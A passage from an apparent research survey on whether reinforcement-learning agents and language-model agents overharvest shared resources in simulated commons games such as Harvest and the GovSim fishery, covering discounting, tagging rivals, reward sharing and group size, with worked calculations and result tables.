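When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a version of the game called Harvest, also attributes the recovery to excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

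Tagging does not preserve the stock if the agents still in the game take everything. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that in a two-agent version of Harvest, agents that left each other alone and sometimes waited for regrowth earned about 0.3 per step each, while agents that stunned each other with tags and stripped the map earned about 0.06.

Agents may also tag more than is good for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared trained agents that tagged others with the beam to trained agents that did not. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging no matter how many others did, but the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not tag.

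### Territories

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It learned to stay in a small part of the map and drive the others out. It collected more apples than they did and kept its territory well stocked, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map.

The tagging agent had in effect become the sole owner of its territory. Perolat and colleagues point out that people have also divided shared resources into territories, especially in fisheries.

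They then gave every agent the beam and used walls to divide the map into regions. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent that learned to guard one could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region had denser apples. On maps with more entrances or no inner walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

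### Would a lone agent always conserve?

As noted earlier, Perolat and colleagues' claim that a lone agent could always do better by not depleting its resource conflicts with Clark's result. Their experiment fits the claim, since an agent alone on a small map learned a nearly optimal, sustainable policy. But that agent had a discount factor of 0.99, and a rough calculation suggests that a less patient agent might do better to eat everything.

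Suppose one apple is left in a patch, with m empty sites within two squares of it. An agent that eats the apple gets 1 now, and nothing grows there again. If the agent instead leaves it as a seed and eats only the apples that grow around it, it collects about 0.01m apples per step. That income is worth about

0.01m/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 this equals m, so leaving the apple is better if it has more than one empty site nearby. At γ = 0.9 it equals 0.1m, so leaving the apple is better only if it has more than ten. Only 12 sites lie within two squares, so an agent with γ = 0.9 should usually eat the last apple.

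This estimate ignores travel time and rivals. It also assumes the agent eats each new apple immediately, although leaving some would speed up regrowth. A cluster of apples can therefore be worth keeping even when a single apple is not.

But the stock can grow by at most 24% per step on average. An empty site's chance of regrowth is never more than 0.02 for each apple nearby, a ratio it reaches with five apples, and each apple has at most 12 sites around it. At γ = 0.8, the discount rate is 25% per step, which is higher than the stock's maximum growth rate. If we ignore travel, a lone agent with that discount rate does best to eat everything, however the apples are arranged.

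### What rivals do to the value of a seed

If twelve agents share the new apples equally, an agent that leaves a seed can expect only a twelfth of them. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the seed would need more than 12 empty sites around it to be worth leaving, which is impossible.

Another agent might also eat the seed. If the chance of this is 10% per step, the seed is worth about 0.01m/(1 − 0.9γ), even if the agent that left it collects every apple that grows in the meantime. The table shows how many empty sites a seed needs to be worth leaving.

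| Discount factor γ | No rivals | 10% chance per step that a rival eats the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 14.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a lone agent much more willing to conserve but makes little difference to an agent with rivals. The fish war model gave a similar result.

These estimates also help explain why tagging protects the stock. An agent that drives rivals away is more likely to find its seed still there and can expect to collect more of the apples that grow from it.

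### How many agents are too many?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of group size more directly in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They used Commons Harvest, a related game with six patches of apples and episodes of 2,000 steps. They trained a lone agent with PPO, the algorithm used in the simulated fisheries described earlier, then added agents one at a time until there were seven. They repeated the process five times.

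Groups of two to four agents sustained the harvest in all five runs. Groups of five to seven quickly ate every apple, so nothing could grow back and the harvest collapsed. The researchers' explanation, which matches the theory of sharing, is that each agent bears a smaller share of the loss from slower regrowth as the group grows.

The limit of four probably depends on the map and the training method. The tests of different group sizes were also not independent, because each larger group started with agents trained in the smaller one. But adding agents gradually does not fully explain the collapse, because seven agents trained together, starting from policies that each had learned alone, did not learn to conserve either.

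Willis and colleagues then measured how much the agents had to share their rewards before they would conserve. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i's reward becomes

sRᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (sum of the others' rewards).

Agents care only about their own harvest at s = 1 and weigh everyone's harvest equally at s = 1/n. The self-interest level is the largest s at which agents still do as well as a fully cooperative group.

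The researchers started with seven agents that had learned to strip the map, then lowered s, the share of its own reward that each agent kept, in stages. The group's average total reward was 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. Lowering s further did not increase the reward, so they put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33, which means the agents had to give away roughly 70% of their rewards.

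That is more sharing than the incentives alone seem to require. At s = 0.29, an agent gets 0.29 from an apple it eats. If it leaves the apple and every member of the group is equally likely to eat the one that grows from it, the agent can expect to get about 0.14, or half as much. Groups of four conserved without reward exchange, even though the later apple was worth only a quarter as much to each agent (0.25 compared with 1).

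The difference may partly reflect where training began. The groups of four were built up from a lone agent that already harvested sustainably, while the groups of seven had to unlearn stripping the map. When Willis and colleagues started seven agents from policies learned alone, a value of s slightly above the measured range was also enough, though the agents took longer to learn.

Even at s = 0.29, the seven agents together harvested less than one agent did alone. Willis and colleagues point out that if all seven shared their rewards equally, they would earn more if one agent harvested while the other six stood in an empty corner.

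### Changing the rewards without changing the agents

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested reward exchange in several versions of Commons Harvest, again with seven agents trained by PPO. The table gives the mean return when agents give different weights to another agent's reward relative to their own. One map is open, and the other has two rooms, each with one entrance.

| Weight on another agent's reward | Open map | Two rooms |
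|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 |

On the open map, agents that learned from their own rewards left an average of 0.91 apples. Agents that shared a common reward left about 24 and earned six times as much. Both groups used the same learning method, so the comparison is good evidence that the conflict between individual and group rewards caused the apple stock to collapse.

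A small amount of reward sharing helped much more on the map with rooms than on the open map. With a weight of 0.25, the return rose from 71 to 191 on the map with rooms and from 67 to 70 on the open one. Guo and colleagues think restraint is harder to learn in an undivided space.

A single selfish agent placed among cooperative ones on the open map severely reduced the others' harvests, because it usually ate the last apple in each patch. The cooperative agents often held back to let the apples regrow, which left more for the selfish one. With two rooms, more than one selfish agent was needed to do severe damage, because a lone agent that emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

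### Why some groups never recover

The recovery in the 2017 experiment may depend on the learning algorithm. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the recovery with deep Q-learning but not with PPO. Their PPO agents, which had γ = 0.99 and could tag one another, learned to deplete the resource and never recovered, even with prolonged training and a range of other settings.

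The researchers suggest that the cause is the experience each algorithm learns from. PPO updates a policy using its most recent behaviour, while deep Q-learning can reuse older experience. Once every agent is depleting the stock, recent experience contains few examples of a healthy stock, so PPO has little data from which to learn that restraint could increase reward.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The reproduction with deep Q-learning was a single run, and the algorithms also differ in how they explore. A better test would add stored experience to PPO and keep everything else the same.

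Willis and colleagues used PPO to train small groups that conserved the stock, so PPO does not always lead to collapse. Their larger groups also recovered once the agents shared enough of their rewards. A collapsed group may therefore need a stronger incentive to recover than a healthy group needs to keep conserving.

Caftory and colleagues got their own PPO agents to recover by replacing the reward for eating apples. They ranked whole episodes by a measure of group success, such as the total harvest, and trained a neural network to predict which actions led to better episodes. Each agent then learned from the network's predictions.

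The agents recovered without a change in their discount factor. In one version, the network gave a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others. This in effect moved part of the future loss from eating the last apple into the present reward. An agent trained this way can learn to leave the last apple even if it discounts future rewards too heavily to wait for regrowth and is unlikely to collect the new apples itself.

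In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) used a different method to make agents consider one another. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards, then used those predictions to judge how well the others were doing. In a seven-agent version of Commons Harvest, the most successful form of this method doubled the total return of ordinary PPO. On average, the agents also ate their apples four times as late in the episode, which suggests they left more to regrow.

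In this version, an agent hit by the beam loses 50 reward instead of being removed from the game, and the agent that fires loses 1. The researchers also trained agents that could see one another's rewards and disliked inequality. These agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their average total return was −1,935. The ability to hurt rivals can therefore greatly reduce returns when it does not also relieve pressure on the stock.

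### A stock that refills at a constant rate

Agents can also exhaust a resource that refills at the same rate no matter how little is left. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) simulated a water store with four learning agents. Each agent opens or closes a valve that supplies one part of society, such as farming or industry, and earns a reward for the water it delivers.

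The store starts with 0.5 units of water, and four open valves together use 0.1 per step. With an inflow of 0.1, all four can stay open. With an inflow of 0.03, the store runs dry in about eight steps and the episode ends, unless the agents close some valves. For the water to last the full 1,000 steps, the valves have to be closed about 70% of the time on average.

Most agents that were rewarded only for their own deliveries and could not communicate showed very little restraint at any inflow. When agents also gave their neighbours' rewards a weight of 0.1, they generally closed their valves more often as water became scarcer. But under three of the seven learning methods, restraint fell sharply at the lowest inflow.

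The researchers also mixed restrained and greedy agents. In their main test, which gave neighbours' rewards a weight of 0.1, NeurComm was the only method that left no agent with an incentive to become greedy. NeurComm lets neighbouring agents learn to send each other messages. Other methods that let agents communicate also had equilibria that were best for the group, but they divided the water unequally.

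The rule of comparing a stock's growth rate with the discount rate does not apply here, because leaving more water in the store does not increase the inflow. Saving water can only help prevent a later shortage, and another agent may use the saved water first.

### How much does discounting explain?

Discounting does not explain the main differences between these groups. Adding a fifth agent to a group of four or replacing individual rewards with a common one does not make any agent less patient. Caftory and colleagues' agents behaved very differently under different rewards even though the discount factor γ stayed at 0.99.

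Discounting can still determine whether a nearly empty patch is worth saving. In the game used by Guo and colleagues, an empty site with one apple nearby has only a 0.001 chance of regrowth per step, a tenth of the chance in the 2017 game. At γ = 0.99, the value they list for another game in their suite, a seed is therefore worth leaving only if it has more than ten empty sites around it. The threshold is the same in the 2017 game at γ = 0.9, because slowing regrowth tenfold has the same effect on a seed's value as raising 1 − γ tenfold.

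In that game, a patient lone agent would still have good reason to preserve a larger cluster of apples. With three apples nearby, the chance of regrowth rises to 0.025, so a well-spaced stock can grow by up to 10% per step, far more than the discount rate of about 1%. But if a patch has already fallen to one apple, even a lone agent may do best to eat it. Agents that share a patch can therefore deplete it to the point where discounting makes the last apple worth eating.

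None of these experiments changed γ for a whole group while keeping everything else the same, which would be the cleanest test. But Perolat and colleagues placed agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 in the same game, which gives some evidence about the effects of patience.

Another way to separate the two causes is to remove the conflict between agents. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) does this with a form of Q-learning in which an agent updates its estimates only after steps when every agent chose the same action. The agent therefore learns which action would be best if everyone took it, but not what it could gain by taking more than the others.

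In a simulated fishery with up to 200 agents, this method sustained the stock and gave every agent an equal catch, while the comparison methods did worse. The agents could still lose out to a newcomer that took more than its share.

The researchers prove that all the agents' estimates converge on those for the best common policy at the chosen discount factor, γ, so the group in effect solves a sole owner's problem. If γ is low enough that a sole owner would do best to clear the stock, all 200 agents learn to clear it together.

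## Do more patient learning agents protect the stock?

More patient learning agents protect a shared stock if each one would lose enough later by overharvesting now. If an agent can instead gain later by driving its rivals away, patience makes it more aggressive. The evidence for the first effect comes from games in which overuse damages the resource, while the evidence for the second comes from games in which it cannot.

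### Patient agents that attack more

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained two agents to collect apples in a game called Gathering. Each apple gives a reward of 1. As in the commons game, an agent can temporarily remove a rival by tagging it with a beam, but here that takes two hits. The agents learned independently with deep Q-learning, normally with γ = 0.99.

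When Leibo and colleagues varied the discount factor γ, agents with a higher γ used the tagging beam more. The researchers think this is because tagging a rival benefits the tagger only later, when it can collect apples without competition.

A rough calculation shows how much γ can matter. Suppose that two agents normally share the apples equally. One gives up 10 steps of harvesting to tag the other, then has every apple to itself for 25 steps. With γ = 0.9, the lost harvest is worth 6.5 steps of its usual share, and the extra harvest is worth only 3.2. With γ = 0.99, the lost harvest is worth 9.6 steps and the extra harvest 20.1. The two are equal at a γ of about 0.945.

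When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents did not learn to attack. A single agent could not collect the apples as fast as they regrew, so it gained nothing from a rival's absence.

In Gathering, an apple grows back a fixed time after an agent takes it, however few apples are left, so the agents cannot deplete the stock. The result is therefore about conflict, not conservation. More tagging might even help a stock that can run out, as it did in the commons game.

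The delay in the reward does not explain everything that Leibo and colleagues found. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves get a larger reward if both are near the prey when one of them catches it. The more patient wolves hunted alone more often, even though waiting for a partner brings a larger reward later. The researchers do not explain this result. Perhaps γ changes what the agents manage to learn as well as what they have an incentive to do.

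Perolat and colleagues put patient agents (γ = 0.99) and impatient agents (γ = 0.9) together in a commons game where the apples can run out, and plotted each type's average return against the number of impatient agents in the group. The plot is in the paper's appendix, and the text does not discuss its curves.

This design can show which type of agent collects more apples, but it provides weak evidence about conservation. A patient agent could earn more by leaving apples to regrow or by tagging its rivals, and average returns do not distinguish between them.

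### When the threat of collapse makes restraint pay

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) makes the main argument that patience helps. With climate policy in mind, the researchers added the risk of environmental collapse to a public goods game, in which each actor chooses whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the actors stand for cities, states and unions of states, and the researchers also modelled them as reinforcement learners.

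If the collapse is severe enough and far enough off, greater patience can turn a tragedy of the commons, in which each actor does best not to cooperate, into a coordination game, in which each does best to cooperate if the others do. Still greater patience can turn it into what the researchers call a comedy of the commons, in which cooperating is best whatever the others do.

A simplified harvesting game shows how severity, timing and group size enter. Suppose that overharvesting gains an agent g in the current step and adds δ to the chance that the stock collapses before the next one. While the stock is in a collapsed state, the agent loses L per step. The stock has a chance u of recovering in each step. The expected loss from a collapse, counted from the step in which it begins, is

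L + γ(1 − u)L + γ²(1 − u)²L + … = L/(1 − γ + γu).

If all the others show restraint, the agent therefore does best to do the same when

g < γδL/(1 − γ + γu).

In this example, an agent in a group of five gains 1 per step by overharvesting, which adds 2 percentage points to the chance of collapse. The table shows the smallest loss per step, L, at which restraint leaves the agent better off.

| Average time to recover | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ approaching 1 |
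|---|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 5.6 | 0.5 | Close to 0 |
| 100 steps | 6.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 steps | 10.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Patience matters most when the stock recovers slowly. If recovery takes 100 steps, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the per-step loss needed to deter overharvesting by five-sixths. If recovery takes 10 steps, the same change cuts it by only about half, and making the agents perfectly patient hardly reduces it further. With a 10-step recovery, an agent that loses less than 5 per step does best to overharvest at any γ. Barfuss and colleagues likewise found conditions under which the tragedy persists even when agents care strongly about the future.

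The likely delay before a collapse also matters. When one agent's overharvesting adds only a little to the chance of collapse in each step, δ is small, so the agent must be more patient or the loss must be larger for restraint to be worthwhile.

Restraint gains an agent little if the other four overharvest, because the stock will probably collapse soon anyway. With γ = 0.99 and a recovery time of 100 steps, the loss above which restraint is the better choice is about 1 if the others show restraint and about 6 if they overharvest. The agent should therefore always overharvest below 1 (the tragedy), do what the others do between 1 and 6 (the coordination game), and always show restraint above 6 (the comedy).

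In larger groups, a collapse has to be more severe to deter overharvesting. If the chance of collapse depends on the share of agents that overharvest, doubling the group halves each agent's effect, so L has to double. Barfuss and colleagues found that in large groups the critical impact approaches a fixed amount per actor. That amount does not depend on how much the public good multiplies contributions, because a member of a large group gets back almost nothing of its own contribution.

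Patience therefore leads actors to cooperate only if the collapse is severe enough. Wolfram Barfuss repeats this condition in a short contribution to *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023). Barfuss and colleagues suggest that polarized beliefs about climate change can threaten global agreements. This fits the calculation, since an actor that expects a small loss has no reason to cooperate, however patient it is.

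### How patient do two agents have to be?

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out when cooperation is stable for reinforcement learners, meaning that agents return to cooperating after a small disturbance to their estimates.

In the simplest game, two agents share a resource that is either in a good state or a degraded one. Each agent can cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises the other agent's reward by b_A in the good state or b_B in the degraded state, while defecting does neither. The next state is good if both agents cooperate and degraded if either defects.

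Suppose that both agents always cooperate. An agent that defects once saves c. The resource then spends one step in the degraded state, where the agent receives b_B instead of b_A. That costs it γ(b_A − b_B), so cooperation is stable if

γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

With c = 1, b_A = 5 and b_B = 2, any γ above one third is enough. If b_B is 4.5, the degraded state is almost as good as the healthy one. The right-hand side is then 2, which no discount factor can reach, so even a perfectly patient agent has no reason to cooperate.

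The agents could instead cooperate only while the resource is good. One defection then ends cooperation permanently, so the threat is greater and the condition is easier to meet. The condition is γ > c/b_A, which is γ > 0.2 in the example.

Too much patience undermines this harsher strategy. Suppose each agent acts at random 1% of the time. In the degraded state, the other agent then has a 0.5% chance of cooperating by accident. A very patient agent values returning to the good state so much that it will keep cooperating despite the lower reward, in the hope of such an accident. By Geng and colleagues' formula, the strategy is stable in the example only if γ is between about 0.20 and 0.985. In their simulations with γ = 0.999, the agents learned to cooperate in both states.

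### How large a group can patience hold together?

Geng and colleagues also studied groups of k agents, each of which decides whether to contribute c to a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by m_A in the good state or m_B in the degraded one, then divides it equally. The chance of degradation equals the share of members that do not contribute. Recovery takes one step, but only if everyone contributes.

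An agent that withholds its contribution in the good state saves c and loses m_A·c/k, its own share of what the contribution would have produced. It also adds 1/k to the chance of spending the next step in the degraded state, where it would earn c(m_A − m_B) less. Contributing is the better choice if

k < m_A + γ(m_A − m_B).

The agents also need an incentive to restore a degraded resource. They have one, for any group size, if γ(m_A − m_B) is at least 1.

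Patience adds very little here. With m_A = 3 and m_B just above 1, the limit on group size is just under 5 even at γ = 1, so at most four members can sustain cooperation. In the good state, members of a group of three already get back what they put in. Patience therefore makes contributing worthwhile in that state only for a group of four, and only if γ is at least slightly above one half.

With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the formula gives a limit of about 4.4. The simulations gave similar results, with cooperation emerging in groups of three and becoming less common as the groups grew.

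The low limit comes largely from the assumption that the resource recovers in a single step. If it instead has a chance u of recovering when everyone contributes, the limit becomes

k < m_A + γ(m_A − m_B)/(1 − γ + γu).

The denominator is the same as in the collapse calculation, because a slower recovery again increases the loss from each lapse. The table shows the largest group that can sustain cooperation in both states, with m_A = 3 and m_B just above 1.

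| Chance of recovery per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| 1% | None | 102 | 184 |

At a 1% chance of recovery, agents with γ = 0.9 have good reason to avoid damaging the resource, but they will not restore it because the benefit is too far off. More patient agents will both avoid damaging the resource and restore it. Patience therefore makes the most difference in this model when the resource recovers slowly.

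Groups that contribute only in the good state can also be large. If a single defection ends cooperation for good, the limit becomes m_A + γ(m_A − 1)/(1 − γ). With m_A = 3, groups can have up to 20 agents at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. The factor γ/(1 − γ) also appears in Hannesson's limit on the number of harvesters that can cooperate, which likewise assumes permanent punishment. But the two-agent game suggests that random actions can easily disrupt this strategy.

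The resource in these games resembles a renewable stock only loosely, because even when degraded it is never completely gone, and the agents can restore it by cooperating. A fishery with no fish left, or a patch with no apples, does not recover however patient the harvesters become.

### Why patience may not repair a collapse

A higher γ can make cooperation stable without making defection unstable. In both of Geng and colleagues' games, universal defection remains stable at every γ when agents rarely explore. The resource recovers only if every agent cooperates, so an agent that cooperates alone gives up reward and gets nothing in return.

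The simulated agents escaped universal defection, but not through patience alone. They learned from small batches of experience, and chance differences between batches sometimes shifted their estimates enough for cooperation to begin. In a separate coordination game, smaller batches sped up the escape.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this trap more closely. Two agents earn rewards only while their environment is prosperous. Any defection degrades it, and it then has a 5% chance of recovering in each step, whatever the agents do. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 5.

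With these numbers, mutual cooperation is worth maintaining if γ is above about 0.2. Yet at γ = 0.9, agents that explored little learned to cooperate from only about half of the possible starting policies. Those that started with a strong tendency to defect kept defecting.

To encourage exploration, the researchers gave the agents a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which weakened old habits. A moderate bonus removed the trap, and the agents learned to cooperate from every starting policy that gave both actions some chance. A larger bonus also weakened the habit of cooperating.

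This may help explain why the PPO agents of Caftory and colleagues never recovered in the commons game, although their γ was 0.99.

What the agents can observe matters too. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied learners that only partly observe the state of their environment. These learners often needed more exploration and less weight on future rewards than fully informed agents to reach good outcomes. In a harvesting task with a single agent, partial information could even lead to better results sooner. The γ that works best for an agent with perfect information may therefore work poorly for one that cannot fully observe the stock.

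Cooperation in a simulation also doesn't prove that the agents are patient. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, two Q-learners play a game in which defecting is always better and there is no resource to protect. If they start with optimistic estimates and explore little, they still cooperate most of the time, because whenever both switch to defecting, they quickly learn that mutual defection gives low rewards and switch back. The cooperation disappears if they explore more. The condition for cooperation depends on the exploration rate and the ratio of cost to benefit, but not on γ.

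### Patience when there is no stock

Several studies find that patience promotes cooperation in games without a stock. In these games, an agent cooperates because of how the others will react.

Geng and colleagues studied two agents that remember only the previous round. The agents can learn to cooperate after both made the same choice and to defect after they made different ones. This strategy is stable if the discount factor γ is above c/(b − c), where c is what an agent gives up by cooperating and b is what the other agent gains. With b = 5 and c = 1, γ must be above 0.25. If agents instead rely on each other's reputations, γ multiplied by the chance of seeing a reputation must exceed c/b, so patience does not help an agent whose partners cannot find out what it did.

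*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) reports that the share of cooperators rises with γ, except over a certain range of the multiplier on contributions. *Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (2024), which trains agents that take account of others, finds that patient agents that explore little are more likely to return occasional kindness.

These results apply to harvesting only if agents can observe and respond to each other's catches. They don't show whether an agent would leave fish in the water so that the stock can grow.

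### When does patience lead to restraint, and when to exclusion?

A patient agent will give up some reward now for a larger gain later. It can do this by leaving an apple to seed new ones or by driving off a rival. Which one it learns depends on how much reward it must give up for each and how much of the later gain it can keep.

In the commons game, the two investments reinforce each other. Suppose a single apple is surrounded by 12 empty sites, each with a 1% chance per step of producing a new apple, as estimated earlier. If the agent collects all the new apples but a rival has a 10% chance per step of eating the original, the original is worth about 1.1 apples at γ = 0.99. Without rivals, it is worth 12. Removing the rival therefore gains a patient agent about 11 apples. At γ = 0.9, the value rises only from 0.6 to 1.2.

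The patient agent therefore has much more reason to keep rivals away and, once they are gone, to leave the apple alone. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, where γ = 0.99, the only agent that could tag others did both in the territory it guarded.

Patience favours excluding other agents, but not harvesting less, when the resource regrows at the same rate regardless of harvest, as in Gathering, because leaving an apple uneaten brings no extra growth. It favours harvesting less when agents cannot remove one another and each agent's overharvesting noticeably increases its own later losses. This is most likely when the group is small, the collapse is severe and recovery is slow.

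In a large group that can neither exclude rivals nor respond to their catches, patience may produce neither, as in the fish war model.

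## Do language models deplete shared stocks in simulations?

Language models often deplete shared stocks in simulations, but some sustain them, and a single model can do either depending on how its prompt is worded. It is hard to tell how much of the depletion comes from discounting, because a prompted model has no discount factor that anyone can look up.

### The GovSim fishery

Much of the evidence comes from GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, each run by a language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month they privately choose their catches, then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain, and otherwise the simulation stops after 12 months.

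A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, because the 50 tons left behind double to 100. Each agent can therefore catch 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing more.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) notes that most groups in the original experiments failed to preserve the stock. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) attributes the weaker models' failures to greedy overharvesting. The agents did significantly better when they reasoned about what would happen if everyone acted as they did. This result helped inspire the Kant-Q algorithm of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

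### How patient does a fisher have to be?

Suppose N agents split the 50 tons equally each month, and one of them considers taking the other 50 tons as well. It would gain 50 tons now and lose its share, 50/N, in every later month. Restraint is the better choice if

(50/N) × γ/(1 − γ) > 50,

which simplifies to

γ > N/(N + 1).

The threshold for γ is 0.5 for a lone agent and about 0.83 for a group of five. A γ of 0.83 means a discount rate of 20% a month, which compounds to roughly 790% a year. Five agents about as patient as ordinary people would therefore have good reason not to empty the lake, if they expected one another to hold back.

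Smaller excesses are harder to prevent. Suppose one of five agents takes 5 extra tons, so that 45 remain and grow to 90. The group can restore the lake by catching 40 tons the next month instead of 50, which reduces each member's catch by 2 tons. The agent that overfished gains 5 tons and later loses 2, so it benefits at any γ. The group therefore needs some way of responding to small excesses, even if its members are perfectly patient.

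If the agents know which month is the last, none of them has a reason to hold back in any month. Fish left in the lake after month 12 are worthless, so all five agents try to take everything and get about 20 tons each. In month 11, an agent can therefore take the 50 tons that the group would otherwise leave, or leave them and expect 20 tons from the doubled stock. Even a very patient agent does better by taking them. Since the others reason the same way, nobody expects any fish to survive month 11, which removes the reason for restraint in month 10, and so on back to the first month. A lone agent with γ above 0.5 would wait until month 12 to empty the lake, much like the sole harvester in the bay.

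### Q-learners on the same lake

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained Q-learners on GovSim's rules with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. They treated the 12-month limit as a reset, so the agents had no last month to exploit. Selfish agents learned from their own catches, and team-reward agents learned from the group's average catch. Kant-Q agents learned a shared policy from the months when their catches matched.

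The table gives the results for five agents. Equality is 1 when all catches are the same, and over-use is the share of individual monthly catches above the sustainable amount.

| Type of learner | Months survived | Catch per agent (tons) | Equality | Over-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 99% |
| Team reward, 50% random actions in training | 12 | 2 | 0.84 | 0% |
| Team reward, 10% random actions in training | 12 | 113 | 0.70 | 16% |
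| Shared policy (Kant-Q) | 12 | 120 | 1.00 | 0% |

The selfish agents emptied the lake in the first month, although their γ was above the threshold of 0.83. They could have sustained the stock if each had caught 10 tons when the lake was full and as much as possible when it wasn't, since none of them would then gain by taking more from a full lake. This strategy was probably hard to learn because each agent acted at random half the time during training, and its random requests averaged about 21 tons, roughly twice the sustainable amount. If an agent left fish in the lake, the others would usually have taken them.

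Team rewards removed the conflict over the total catch but not over how to divide it. The team-reward agents came close to the best total when they took fewer random actions, but some caught much more than others. They learned to catch almost nothing when they took more random actions, perhaps because other agents' random catches already exceeded what the lake could replace.

In a group of 200, self-interested agents would limit their catch only if their discount factor, γ, were above 0.995, so they could not sustain the lake at γ = 0.9. The Kant-Q agents still caught 120 tons each, because agents that share a policy only need a γ above 0.5, the same threshold as for a sole owner.

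This success depended on coordination during training. The Kant-Q agents shared a random seed, so they all tried the same catches at the same time. When five of them explored independently, their choices rarely matched, and the fishery lasted only 5.4 months on average.

### Which language models sustain the lake?

Rehm tested eight language models in a version of GovSim where each agent needs 7 tons of fish a month to stay in the game. An agent can use its savings to cover a shortfall, but it drops out if its savings run out. The table gives the results for an ordinary 100-ton lake, with five runs per model. A month counts as overfished if the group catches more than half of what the lake can hold.

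| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Runs that lasted with nobody starving | Months overfished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 7% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 23% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

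Haiku's groups destroyed the fishery in about three months, while GPT-5.4 Mini's agents each took the 7 tons they needed and never endangered it. Mistral Large 3's groups never overfished, but they caught so little that, on average, fewer than two of the five agents remained at the end. With five runs per model, the difference between 60% and 80% is a single run. None of the eight models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

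Extremely large catches had become rare. At most about 1% of individual catches exceeded the sustainable catch for the whole group. When these models overfished, it was mainly because moderate catches added up to too much.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and changed the prompt. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played GovSim without communicating, in 50 games for each of three stories: a fishery, a shared pasture and a pollution problem. The table shows survival in months, converted from survival rates that appear to be shares of the 12 months.

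| What the prompt asks each agent to do | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Predict the others' actions, then respond | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Work out how the group should divide the task | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

Predicting what the other agents would do helped somewhat in the fishery but hardly at all in the other stories. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent has a reason to harvest first if it expects the others to harvest. The most successful prompt directed the agents towards a common plan, so its success shows that the model can follow such a plan but doesn't show that it became more patient.

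### When the lake can't feed everyone

Rehm also examined a shrinking lake where the agents can make their own laws. In two versions, the lake's capacity falls by up to 15 tons a month, to either 65 or 56 tons. Five agents need 35 tons a month, but at those sizes the lake can sustainably supply only 32.5 or 28 tons. In the 65-ton version, the group can make up the difference by saving some of its early catch. In the 56-ton version, the lake can feed only four agents, so a group without enough savings has to remove a member or let one starve.

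After each catch, the agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. The software tests each proposal and shows the agents its immediate effects. The agents enact laws by majority vote. The table gives the share of the 40 runs in each case that lasted 12 months with nobody starving.

| Final capacity of the lake | Without laws | With laws |
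|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 52.5% | 75% |
| 65 tons | 5% | 5% |
| 56 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

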